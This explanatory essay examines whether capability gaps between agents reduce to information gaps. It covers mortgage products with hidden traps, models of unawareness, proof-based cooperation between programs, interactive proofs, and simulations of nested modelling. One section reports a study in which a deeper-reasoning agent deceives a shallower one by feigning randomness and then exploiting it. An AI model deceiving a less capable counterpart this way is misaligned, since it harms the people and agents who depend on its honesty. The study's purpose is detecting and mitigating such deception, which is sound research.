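Once somebody has drawn such a conclusion, it resembles private information. The companies and the governments now know something that others don't, and the companies have restricted access to it. But it is harder to protect than a seller's lowest price, because others with enough capability could work it out from public mathematics. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and another developer with equally capable models might do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this risk by noting that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Secrecy preserves their information advantage only while others lack the capability to rediscover what they found.

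### Handing over data, answers and methods

If a capability gap were only an information gap, some message should be able to close it. Suppose an agent has the number 39888977 but cannot factor it. Sending the factors, 7019 and 5683, closes the gap, and the agent can confirm them with one multiplication, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. For this question, then, a conclusion that the agent couldn't reach itself can be supplied in the same way as a missing fact.

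Even after someone tells a chess beginner the right move, her weak reasoning leaves her with a problem of trust. She cannot tell good advice from bad, so she needs some reason to believe the adviser, much as a used-car buyer needs a reason to believe the seller.

Cryptographic attacks also vary in how easy they are to verify. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers can send their code to anyone, who can then watch it recover keys and sign messages. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts may still have to confirm that it proves the theorem that matters.

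Even an answer that is easy to check settles only one question. Knowing the factors of 39888977 doesn't help anyone factor the next number. To match a grandmaster by being given answers, the beginner would need a good reply to every position that might come up. The grandmaster works out each move when he sees the position, and doesn't have such a list either. One can usually say which facts an uninformed agent lacks, but nobody can list in advance everything a less capable agent will miss, because that depends on the situations it will meet.

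Finzi and colleagues offer some evidence that learned structure carries over to new situations. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict, because a model had to work out how the players had reached that position. Models trained on this format also learned more structure and did better on tasks outside their training. The difference in structure disappeared when the models had little computation. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

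Some capability gaps can be restated as information gaps because sharing a method, rather than an answer, closes them. A person who doesn't know long division, for example, can learn it from a page of instructions. But the recipient also needs the resources to carry out the method. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a learning procedure that is simple to describe. As Finzi and colleagues point out, having that description is very different from having the result of running the procedure for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

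If the developer shared the finished program and a computer to run it on, the weaker agent would then play as well as AlphaZero. This closes the gap by giving the weaker agent a stronger agent to use, so it doesn't show that the weaker agent lacked only information. Know-how falls between the two asymmetries. It makes sense to treat it as information if the weaker agent can apply it with its own time and memory, and as capability if it cannot.

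### Defences that depend on good reasoning

An agent that lacks information can still protect itself. It can *discount*, as the used-car buyers did when they lowered their offers to allow for lemons. It can *screen* by offering a choice that leads the other side to reveal what it knows. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy that makes the driver pay for small accidents, which appeals mostly to careful drivers. It can also draw conclusions from silence, such as a seller's failure to produce any repair records.

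*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry* describes a subtler inference of this kind. A bank wants to sell 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank knows whether the default rate is 10% or 15%, but the buyers don't. If the rate is 15%, the bank sells the whole pool for $85 million, which is what cautious buyers will pay. If the rate is 10%, the pool is worth $90 million, but buyers would still pay only $85 million. So the bank instead sells a claim to the first $80 million of payments and keeps the riskier remainder. Buyers who realise that a bank with a 15% default rate would have sold the whole pool can infer that the rate is 10%, and they pay close to $80 million.

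The buyers get a fair price without seeing any of the bank's data, because they can reason about why it made the offer. Buyers who couldn't follow that reasoning would lose this protection, and a bank can also make its products too complex for any buyer to check.

Because of these defences, the restatement gives the wrong prediction about exploitation. A perfect reasoner with accurate probabilities doesn't lose on average by accepting offers, however few facts it has, because it considers what each offer reveals before accepting. If the bank offered it the whole pool of mortgages, it would infer that the default rate is 15% and pay no more than $85 million. A weak reasoner might treat the two rates as equally likely and pay $87.5 million for it. A modeller who represents the weak reasoner as a perfect one with fewer facts will expect caution from an agent that is easy to exploit. The modeller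 could instead give the agent inaccurate probabilities, but then its losses would come from its own mistakes, not from what the seller is hiding.

A story about Sherlock Holmes shows that someone can have the data they need and still fail to draw the right conclusion. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, imagine a house with a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. One night neither animal makes a sound. Holmes concludes that neither a person nor a dog broke in. Watson hears the same silence but doesn't see its significance, so he still thinks that a person, a dog or nobody may have broken in.

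### Possibilities an agent has never considered

Watson may never have thought about what the dog would do if someone broke in. Economists call this *unawareness*. A possibility someone is unaware of is missing from their picture of the situation, rather than present but considered unlikely. Dekel and colleagues mention a person who has a house built without ever considering that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know about the regulations and doesn't realize there is something they don't know.

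Unawareness is a problem for the restatement because the usual models of information cannot represent it. Dekel and colleagues prove this from three conditions, which seem hard to deny:

- *Plausibility*: if you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
- *KU introspection*: you never know that you are unaware of some specific thing.
- *AU introspection*: if you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

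Suppose Watson is unaware of the possibility of an intruder. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of that unawareness. Plausibility then implies that he doesn't know the statement "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the possibility of an intruder." But by KU introspection, this statement is true in every state. A standard model treats all statements that are true in every state as the same statement, so Watson also doesn't know trivial truths such as "either it is raining or it isn't".

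Most models assume that everyone knows all such truths, and under that assumption Watson cannot be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also try a much weaker assumption, that anyone who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as "if there is an intruder, there is an intruder". Watson doesn't know even those, so he must be unaware of everything and know nothing. Under either assumption, a standard model cannot represent a sensible person who has overlooked one thing.

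Economists still disagree about how much this rules out. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent naturally fails to know some trivial truths, so a proof that assumes otherwise is not a fair test of the model. He proposes a revised assumption and finds that the standard model then allows for unawareness. His objection to the stronger assumption is reasonable, but by itself it doesn't answer the version of the proof that uses the weaker one.

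Others have changed the model. Dekel and colleagues sketch one in which the agent has its own subjective states, and a statement it has never considered is neither true nor false in those states. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed a general model for several individuals who may each be unaware of different things. Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems* uses this approach to study agents that reason well except that some theorems have never occurred to them. This comes close to describing a capability gap as unawareness, but only for agents that make no other kind of mistake.

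### Brunnermeier's shared map

Brunnermeier distinguishes having different information from having a different understanding of the world. In his definition, an agent *understands* a phenomenon, relative to a question, if it has a representation of the world whose answer to that question would not change with any further correct detail about the underlying causes. The question specifies what the agent wants to find out, the changes in circumstances that the answer must survive, and how much error is acceptable. In symbols, a representation M is good enough if

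‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ and every relevant change *i*, where *a* is the answer and ε the acceptable error.

Brunnermeier's definition of understanding doesn't require a complete explanation. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't find out how it works until 1971. The discovery didn't change how doctors prescribed it, so by this definition society already understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it.

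Brunnermeier calls understanding *asymmetric* when, for some set of questions, one party meets this standard in predicting the other's responses, but the other's best picture of the first party falls short of it and leads to systematic misreading. The party that understands more can still lack much of the other's knowledge. Understanding is not asymmetric if neither party can predict the other.

Brunnermeier compares understanding to having the right map and thinking to tracing a route on it. In ordinary information asymmetry, both parties have the same map but have received different signals about where they are. He classifies level-*k* reasoning differently, as "asymmetric thinking under symmetric understanding". In the two-thirds guessing game, a player who reasons one step ahead and a player who reasons three steps ahead know the same rules and take the same steps in the same order, but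 the second player takes two more.

Brunnermeier uses AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move as an example of a difference between maps. Neither AlphaGo nor the human experts could examine every continuation, so both judged positions by learned patterns, and the experts' patterns made the move look like a mistake. Once commentators understood its logic, he writes, the asymmetry disappeared.

When two agents share a map, we can describe the weaker one as uncertain about a statement that both can express, such as "the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1". If their maps differ, there may be no such statement, which makes the capability gap harder to restate as an information gap. Brunnermeier adds that Harsanyi's approach fails for an AI whose decisions nobody can explain. Economists design institutions that give people a reason to report their type truthfully, but he argues that such an AI has no type to report,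 and that its explanations come from the same opaque process as its decisions.

The line between thinking and understanding is less clear than the map metaphor suggests. Brunnermeier argues that if AlphaGo had merely reasoned a few steps further on a shared map, the experts would have recognised the logic of its move as soon as they traced it. They did recognise it eventually, and his account doesn't establish that they needed new concepts rather than more time. A player with unlimited time could examine every continuation and wouldn't need patterns. AlphaGo's patterns came from an enormous amount of earlier computation, so what looks like a different map may be the accumulated result of more thinking. Brunnermeier describes his links to existing economic theory as exploratory.

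### Enlarging the set of states

Someone who wants to keep the restatement can reply to each of these objections that the model was too small. If an agent fails to draw a conclusion, we can add impossible states in which the conclusion is false. If it has never thought of a possibility, we can give it subjective states that leave the possibility out. In the enlarged model, the weaker agent again just has less information. Lipman's theorem and the model by Heifetz and colleagues show that this can be done rigorously, at least for some kinds of agent.

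The reply works well for describing what an agent has already done, or would do in cases we know about, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do next. Lipman's method requires the modeller to know how the agent would choose after every piece of information it might receive, so the modeller must already know which conclusions the agent can draw. The modeller assumes the agent's capability and then represents it as a set of states, so we cannot use the model to predict what the agent will miss in a situation the modeller left out.

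Different sets of impossible states can also fit the same choices, so it is hard to say exactly what information the agent lacks. An ordinary information gap, such as a hidden repair record, involves a definite fact that somebody could disclose.

Lipman also notes that his model excludes agents with a fixed amount of time or computation. Suppose an agent has time for only one step of reasoning, so it can infer B from A, or C from B, but not C from A. In Lipman's model, if A is at least as informative to the agent as B, and B is at least as informative as C, then A must be at least as informative as C. The one-step agent violates this rule, so no set of impossible states can represent it in the way his theorem requires. Real agents all have limits of this kind. A later model might include them, but it would have to specify how much reasoning the agent can do, which describes its capability.

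The restatement is therefore most convincing for a single question whose answer is easy to check, such as what the factors of a given number are. Telling the agent the answer solves the problem, so it makes little practical difference whether we say the agent lacked the answer or the ability to find it. In a long negotiation, however, no disclosure made at the start can cover every question the weaker agent will face. Each offer raises new questions, and the opponent can choose offers that raise ones the weaker agent will answer badly.

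## Offers and promises that the weaker agent cannot check

An offer can hide something even when all its terms are public, if finding it takes more computation than the other side has. The contract with the 10,000-digit number works this way, but nobody would buy one. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge, also describes a more realistic case, based on the mortgage products that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis.

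Promises can fail for the same reason. An agent may sincerely bind itself and publish the exact terms, but still not convince another agent that cannot work out what those terms imply.

### Hiding bad mortgages in plain sight

A bank holds N classes of mortgages, with C mortgages in each. A class might be the loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. In a good class, each mortgage is equally likely to pay 1/C or nothing, so the class pays 1/2 on average. In a lemon class, every mortgage defaults. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n.

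If the bank sold all the mortgages as one lot, buyers would pay (N − n)/2, the value in the average case, and a bank with few lemons would get less than its mortgages are worth. To avoid this, the bank repackages the mortgages into M products, each containing D mortgages from D different classes. A product pays a fixed N/(3M) if defaults stay below a threshold set somewhat above D/2, and nothing otherwise. Everyone can see which mortgages are in which product.

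Suppose there are 10,000 classes of 40 mortgages, and the bank makes 1,000 products of 400 mortgages each. A product pays 3.33 as long as no more than 240 of its mortgages default. Without lemons, about 200 default, and the total almost never passes 240. Now suppose 200 classes are lemons. If the bank assigns mortgages to products at random, each product gets about 8 mortgages from those classes, expected defaults rise to 204, and the products are still very safe.

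The bank does better by concentrating the lemons. The 200 lemon classes contain 8,000 mortgages, and the bank puts 100 of them into each of 80 products and none into the other 920. In each of those 80 products, all 100 lemons default, along with about half of the other 300 mortgages. The product averages 250 defaults and fails about 86% of the time. Buyers lose about 230 in total, more than twice the extra 100 that the lemon classes would have paid if they had been good. The bank gains the difference, because a failed product pays nothing and the bank keeps what the good mortgages in it earned.

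In general, a bank that loads *m* products with lemons costs buyers about *m*N/(3M), the full payout of those products. (In the example this comes to 267, which is slightly too high because some loaded products still pay out.) Each product needs fairly few lemons to fail. The number of defaults among D independent mortgages normally varies by only about √D, so a few times √D extra defaults will push an otherwise safe product over its threshold. Arora and colleagues call the loaded products a "boobytrap".

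### One portfolio, two buyers

A buyer with unlimited computing power would detect this. It doesn't know which classes are lemons, but a random assignment would almost never put the same small set of classes together in the same products so often. The buyer therefore checks whether any set of 2n classes is heavily over-represented in some group of *m* products. If it finds none, the portfolio is worth almost as much as one without lemons, and the buyer can pay a good price without knowing which classes are bad. A bank that faces such buyers has no reason to rig the assignment.

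Real buyers cannot check every possible set of 200 classes out of 10,000, because the number of sets has 425 digits. In a market as small as the example, however, they could find the trap by counting how many products each pair of classes shares. Two lemon classes would appear together in about 20 products, while two classes placed at random would share fewer than two. Under the assumptions that Arora and colleagues make, a trap can stay hidden only if it contains at most roughly n√(M/N) products, which is about 32 in the example, though that formula becomes reliable only as the market grows. They expect most of their effects to be significant once the numbers reach the thousands, but the example suggests that a profitable trap may need a considerably larger market.

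The bank's private information is the same whichever buyer it meets. Whether that information costs the buyer anything depends on what the buyer can compute. Arora and colleagues work out how much 2n lemon classes reduce the value of several kinds of product, leaving out constant factors:

| What the bank sells | Loss if buyers can rule out a trap | Loss if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Unpackaged mortgages | n | n |
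| All-or-nothing products | n × N/(M√D), much less than n | n√(N/M), more than n |
| Products whose payout shrinks gradually | n × N/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)), less than n |
| One all-or-nothing product built from many others | Almost nothing | N/4, almost the entire payout |

The second and fourth rows are for markets with many more classes than products. Packaging removes most of the harm from lemons when the buyer can check, but all-or-nothing packaging makes that harm worse when the buyer cannot.

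Under the disclosure test, this is an information asymmetry, because if the bank named the lemon classes, any buyer could count how many of them were in each product. But the test does not show that more computing power would also solve the problem, without any disclosure. The bank does not have to be more capable than the buyer, since planting a trap is easy even for someone who could never find one. The problem depends on the buyer's ability relative to the difficulty of the search. Capability *asymmetry* matters when buyers compete. If one of them could detect traps, it would buy the sound portfolios and leave the rest to its rivals.

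### The cautious buyer and the honest seller

A buyer that knows it cannot check for traps can assume that every portfolio contains one and offer less. This protects the buyer and shifts the loss to honest sellers. Arora and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants cash and so values a dollar of future mortgage payments at 90 cents. Compared with what it would get if buyers knew everything, the bank loses 6.23% of the value of a lemon-free portfolio if it sells its mortgages unpackaged. Packaging cuts the loss to 2.34% if buyers can check for traps but raises it to 8.54% if they cannot. The bank would lose only slightly more, 9%, by selling nothing. The two packaging figures depend on assumed ranges for the products' value.

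The honest bank has no obvious way to prove that it has set no trap. A trap can be proved to exist by listing the classes and products involved, but proving that there is none seems to require ruling out every possible combination, and most computer scientists doubt that a short proof exists in general. In some versions of the model, buyers couldn't prove tampering even after seeing which mortgages defaulted. This also makes the theory hard to test on historical data, and there is no direct evidence that any bank set such a trap.

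The best-known allegation from the period was about hidden facts instead. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a short-seller help choose especially bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. According to Arora and colleagues, the two banks that bought it didn't know how the mortgages had been selected, and they lost almost $1 billion within months. Telling the banks how the mortgages were selected could have prevented those losses.

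As a remedy, Arora and colleagues propose calculating the products' payouts differently. The trap works because each payout depends on a simple count of defaults, which a seller can shift by controlling about √D mortgages. With the proposed functions, the seller would have to control many more, and the resulting trap would be dense enough for known algorithms to find. Arora and colleagues have shown this only for their simplified market.

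A public lottery would be simpler. If somebody with no stake in the outcome assigned mortgages to products at random, the bank could not use its knowledge to load any product with bad mortgages, and buyers would have no tampering to search for. The bank would have to fix its list of mortgages before the draw and accept the first result, because otherwise it could redraw until it liked the outcome.

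### Whether the trap is still hard to find

The argument depends on an assumption about graphs. The graph here has a point for each class and each product, and a line wherever a product contains a mortgage from a class. A trap is a group of points with many more lines between them than chance would produce. The *planted dense subgraph* assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can distinguish a random graph from one in which somebody has planted such a group, if the group is faint enough. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest version of this assumption that known algorithms allowed, and they point out that better algorithms would reduce the losses they calculate.

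Nobody has proved the assumption, and in autumn 2026 AI systems disproved several similar ones. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be true, needs time 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. The new algorithms need about 2^(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*), which is only slightly less. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that results derived from the hypothesis are now unsupported but may still be true.

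Many of these results need only a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) revisit a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict, and show that it supports much of the same theory with slightly weaker bounds. For example, it still implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can come close, on every graph, to finding the *k* points with the most lines between them.

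That result is about the worst case, so it guarantees only that some graphs are hard to search. The bank makes its graphs by planting a trap in a random assignment, and it needs those graphs to be hard to search. The assumption about planted subgraphs does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, so the refutation neither disproves nor supports it.

*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026), a refutation closer to the subject, gives a faster way to find groups of *k* fully connected points in *hypergraphs*, where each connection joins three or more points. Fischer credits the result almost entirely to AI. This is another worst-case problem, and the new method lowers the exponent in the running time but does not make large groups easy to find.

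Better evidence comes from *planted clique*, a closely related problem in which every point of the hidden group connects to every other. Efficient algorithms can find a hidden clique of about √*n* points in a random graph of *n* points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still conjectures that no efficient algorithm can find substantially smaller ones. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) states a stronger hypothesis, under which even some algorithms slower than polynomial time would fail, and *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (October 2026) still uses it. According to results reviewed in *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026), planted dense subgraphs are at least as hard to find as planted cliques in some ranges of size and density, but a given market may fall outside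 those ranges.

Researchers often support these conjectures by showing that every test based on *low-degree polynomials*, such as counting small patterns of lines, fails to detect a hidden group. They then conjecture that all other efficient tests fail too, as *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) does for planted cliques. But *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a new paper titled "The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false", so the failure of low-degree tests is now weaker evidence that all efficient tests fail.

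The assumption behind the trap still stands, but it is a conjecture, and AI systems could overturn it as they did the others. It also concerns what any algorithm can do, while a buyer has to worry about the methods others already have. A developer might find a fast method and keep it to itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing with the cryptographic weaknesses. Its agents could then spot traps that everyone else believed undetectable.

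### Promises written as programs

A *credible commitment* is a binding promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe will be carried out. It is valuable in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational agents both defect and get 1 each. Both would be better off if each could credibly commit to cooperating if the other did.

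Computer programs can make such promises. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that reads the other player's source code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved that, in any such game, programs can support every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

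Comparing two texts takes almost no ability, so a weak agent can check this promise as easily as a strong one. But if one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the programs defect against each other even though they behave identically.

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

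Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

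### When the proof is too long

FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. Andrew Critch (2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can only consider proofs up to a certain length. Two bounded FairBots still cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. A gap in ability therefore doesn't prevent cooperation here as long as the weaker agent's limit is above the threshold.

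Suppose the argument that leads to cooperation takes 5,000 characters to write out. A strong agent can consider proofs of up to 1 million characters, and a weak one only up to 1,000. The weak agent searches every proof within its limit, finds none showing that the strong agent will cooperate, and defects. Because the weak agent defects, there is no proof that it will cooperate for the strong agent to find. The strong agent therefore defects too, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have received by both cooperating.

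The strong agent's promise was sincere, binding and completely public. It would have cooperated with any agent that it could prove would cooperate in return. Giving the strong agent a limit of 1 billion characters would not change the outcome, because the weak agent still could not complete the argument. The weak agent would also have got 1 against an equally weak opponent running the same program, so the strong agent is not exploiting it. The strong agent loses as much as the weak one, so it has a good reason to help the weak one check the promise.

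The weak agent could adopt a more trusting rule and cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. Two weak agents with this rule and the same low limit would get 2 each. But a strong agent could exploit the rule by writing a program that runs a long calculation and then defects. The weak agent couldn't prove in 1,000 characters that the program defects, so it would cooperate and get 0 while the strong agent got 3. A weak agent that cannot check must therefore either miss good deals or accept some bad ones, as must the buyer of repackaged mortgages.

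### Other reasons promises fail

Promises can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the weaker agent's reasoning, and the remedies are different:

| Why the promise fails | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot bind itself | Its owner can swap the program after the other side has acted | A way to lock the program in place |
| The terms are hidden | The agent publishes only part of its program | Disclosure |
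| The terms are too hard to follow | The program is public and fixed, but the weak agent cannot complete the proof | More computation, or help with checking |

If the owner could swap the program, a perfect reasoner would be no safer, because there would be no reliable promise to reason about. If the terms were hidden, it could only draw conclusions from the secrecy. If the promise were binding and public but too hard for the weaker agent to follow, a perfect reasoner would see that it was good. Hammond and colleagues list commitment problems and information asymmetries as separate risk factors, but this last case doesn't fit neatly under either.

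A published program also helps only if it is the one that runs. The weaker agent needs evidence that it is, and better reasoning can't replace that evidence.

For today's AI agents, the published program would include billions of numerical weights. Nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do in a negotiation, so even the most capable agent could not check such a program much better than the weak agent could. The results on proof-based cooperation apply more directly to ordinary code around the model, such as a payment program that releases money when goods arrive.

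### Shorter promises and ready-made proofs

The strong agent can make a simpler promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could hand over a deposit of more than 1 that it forfeits if it defects. Defecting would then leave it worse off than cooperating, and the weak agent would need to understand only the deposit, not the strong agent's program. But someone has to hold the money and decide whether the strong agent has defected. Simple promises also cover fewer situations. A promise to supply parts for five years has to deal with strikes, price changes and faulty deliveries, and a version short enough for a weak agent to analyse would probably leave most of them out.

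Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would act towards it, and copies the result. Two such programs call each other until one cooperates outright, after an average of 20 calls, and each earlier call then copies that cooperation. The program needs no proofs, so the reasoning is much easier than with FairBot, but each program must be able to run the other. A weak agent might be unable to do this if the strong agent's program needs a data centre.

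The strong agent could instead find the proof and send it with the promise. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10^170 possible strings of just 100 characters, so blind search is impractical even for short proofs. But a computer can check a finished proof of 5,000 characters line by line in a fraction of a second, so the weaker agent doesn't have to trust the sender.

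This would rescue the failed deal if the weak agent's program accepted proofs from outside. Both sides must also use the same formal language, and the weak agent has to understand what the proof establishes. A valid proof that the strong agent will "cooperate" is useless if the program defines the word unexpectedly. A proof short enough to send must also exist, which is doubtful for an honest bank that wants to show its portfolio contains no trap.

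### A weak verifier and a strong prover

When no short proof of a claim is known, a weak verifier can sometimes check it through an *interactive proof*, by asking a powerful prover a series of unpredictable questions. A truthful prover can answer all of them, but a lying one will almost certainly contradict itself.

The classic example is the *sum-check protocol*, which Fortnow invented with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) explains how it verifies a claim about the number of ways to make a logical formula true. Nobody knows of a short written proof for such claims in general.

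The formula "*x* or *y*" is true in three of the four possible cases. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial g(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its values in the four cases add up to 3. The two sides do all arithmetic modulo a prime number such as 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4.

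1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a formula in *x*. The true answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, although the correct value is 6. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true answer is 5 − 4*y*, but the prover sends *y* + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11.
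4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The prover's formula gives 8. The verifier works out g(5, 3) for itself and gets −7, which is 90 modulo 97, so it rejects the claim.

The prover avoids detection only if one of its false formulas gives the same value as the true one at the number the verifier picks. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 97 per round, or about 2% overall. Larger primes make the chance negligible. For a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses, it is below 1 in 10^27, and the verifier needs only a modest number of additions and multiplications.

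The honest prover does nearly all the computation. The standard method goes through every combination of true and false, about 10^30 of them for 100 variables. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis also speed up the prover when the formula has few clauses relative to its number of variables. The verifier's work and its protection against lies stay the same, so it loses nothing when the prover becomes more capable in this way.

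In principle, the honest bank could express "this portfolio contains a trap" as a logical formula and prove interactively that there are zero ways to make the formula true. But with a variable for each class and each product, even the small market in the example would need at least 11,000 variables, and no bank could do the prover's computation. Interactive proofs let a weak agent check a strong agent's claim only if the strong agent can work out the answer.

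The verifier also has to keep its random numbers secret until it uses them, because a prover that knew them in advance could prepare false answers that pass the checks. Both sides must be able to write the claim as an exact formula, which is possible for a claim about what a short program will output but not for a claim that a supplier will act in good faith. Debate, in which two strong agents argue before a weaker judge, is an attempt to extend the idea to claims in ordinary language.

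### Relying on someone else to check

A weak agent can also rely on a third party to check an offer or promise. The third party must be capable enough to check it and have no interest in deceiving the weak agent. The weak agent also needs evidence it can understand that the third party meets both conditions, such as a long public record or an insurer's promise to pay if the check turns out to be wrong. Judging the third party's reliability is often easier than judging the strong agent's program.

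Buyers of mortgage products could turn to credit-rating agencies. But when Arora and colleagues were writing, Moody's and Standard & Poor's evaluated these products with fairly simple simulations that did not test for anything like a planted trap. Their ratings would have protected buyers from such a trap no better than the buyers' own checks.

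## When one agent can model the other but not the reverse

An agent can bargain better if it can predict how the other side will respond to each offer. To do that, it needs a model of the other agent, which may in turn have a model of the first. If one agent can follow more levels of this nested modeling than the other, this is a case of Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding. Computer scientists have simulated such cases, controlling exactly how many levels each agent can follow.

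### Depth of mentalising

An agent's *depth of mentalising* is how many levels of "I think that you think" it can represent about another agent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, count the levels from −1:

- An agent of depth −1 reacts to events and has no model of the other agent.
- An agent of depth 0 assumes that the other has depth −1, and infers what it wants from what it does.
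- An agent of depth 1 assumes that the other has depth 0, so it can predict what the other will believe after each move.
- In general, an agent of depth *k* assumes that the other has depth *k* − 1.

The levels resemble those in the guessing game, but these agents also learn about each other as they play. After each action by its opponent, an agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the types of opponent on its list. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

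A depth-1 agent contains a complete model of a depth-0 agent. To represent the depth-1 agent correctly, the depth-0 agent would need a model that contained a model of itself, which would contain another model of the depth-1 agent, and so on without end. The depth-0 agent's list of possible opponents therefore leaves out the depth-1 agent. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the types on the list.

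This limit applies to agents that predict others by simulating them level by level. Two FairBots can reason about each other without endless regress because they search for a proof instead of running a simulation. So the argument doesn't rule out a weak agent reasoning correctly about a strong one. But an agent that relies on nested simulation has to stop at some level, and an opponent that goes one level further can exploit that.

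### Pretending to be random

In the *ultimatum game*, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, both get nothing. Alon and colleagues simulated 12 rounds between the same two agents, with 1 unit to divide in each round and offers in steps of 0.1.

The receiver has depth 0 and believes that it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two are greedy, with one insisting on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. A greedy sender opens near 0 and raises its offer only after a refusal, so the receiver should refuse its low offers. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the response, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.

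A sender of depth 1 can work this out, so it opens with a fairly generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence as any other.

Suppose the receiver starts by giving the three types equal probability and the opening offer is 0.5. A random sender offers 0.5 one time in 11. If greedy senders choose with as much randomness as the receiver does, they open with 0.5 only about one time in 235. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's probability that the sender is random then rises from 33% to about 91%. The later cuts don't undo this, because in the receiver's model a greedy sender keeps repeating any offer the receiver accepts.

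On average, the deeper sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its minimum share is 0.1, and 70% more if its minimum is 0.5. The generous opening costs it some money, which it recovers in later rounds.

### What a private fact is worth at each depth

Alon and colleagues also simulated a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks game A or game B, and the two agents play it for 12 rounds. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left, middle or right. The table shows what the row player gains:

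| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

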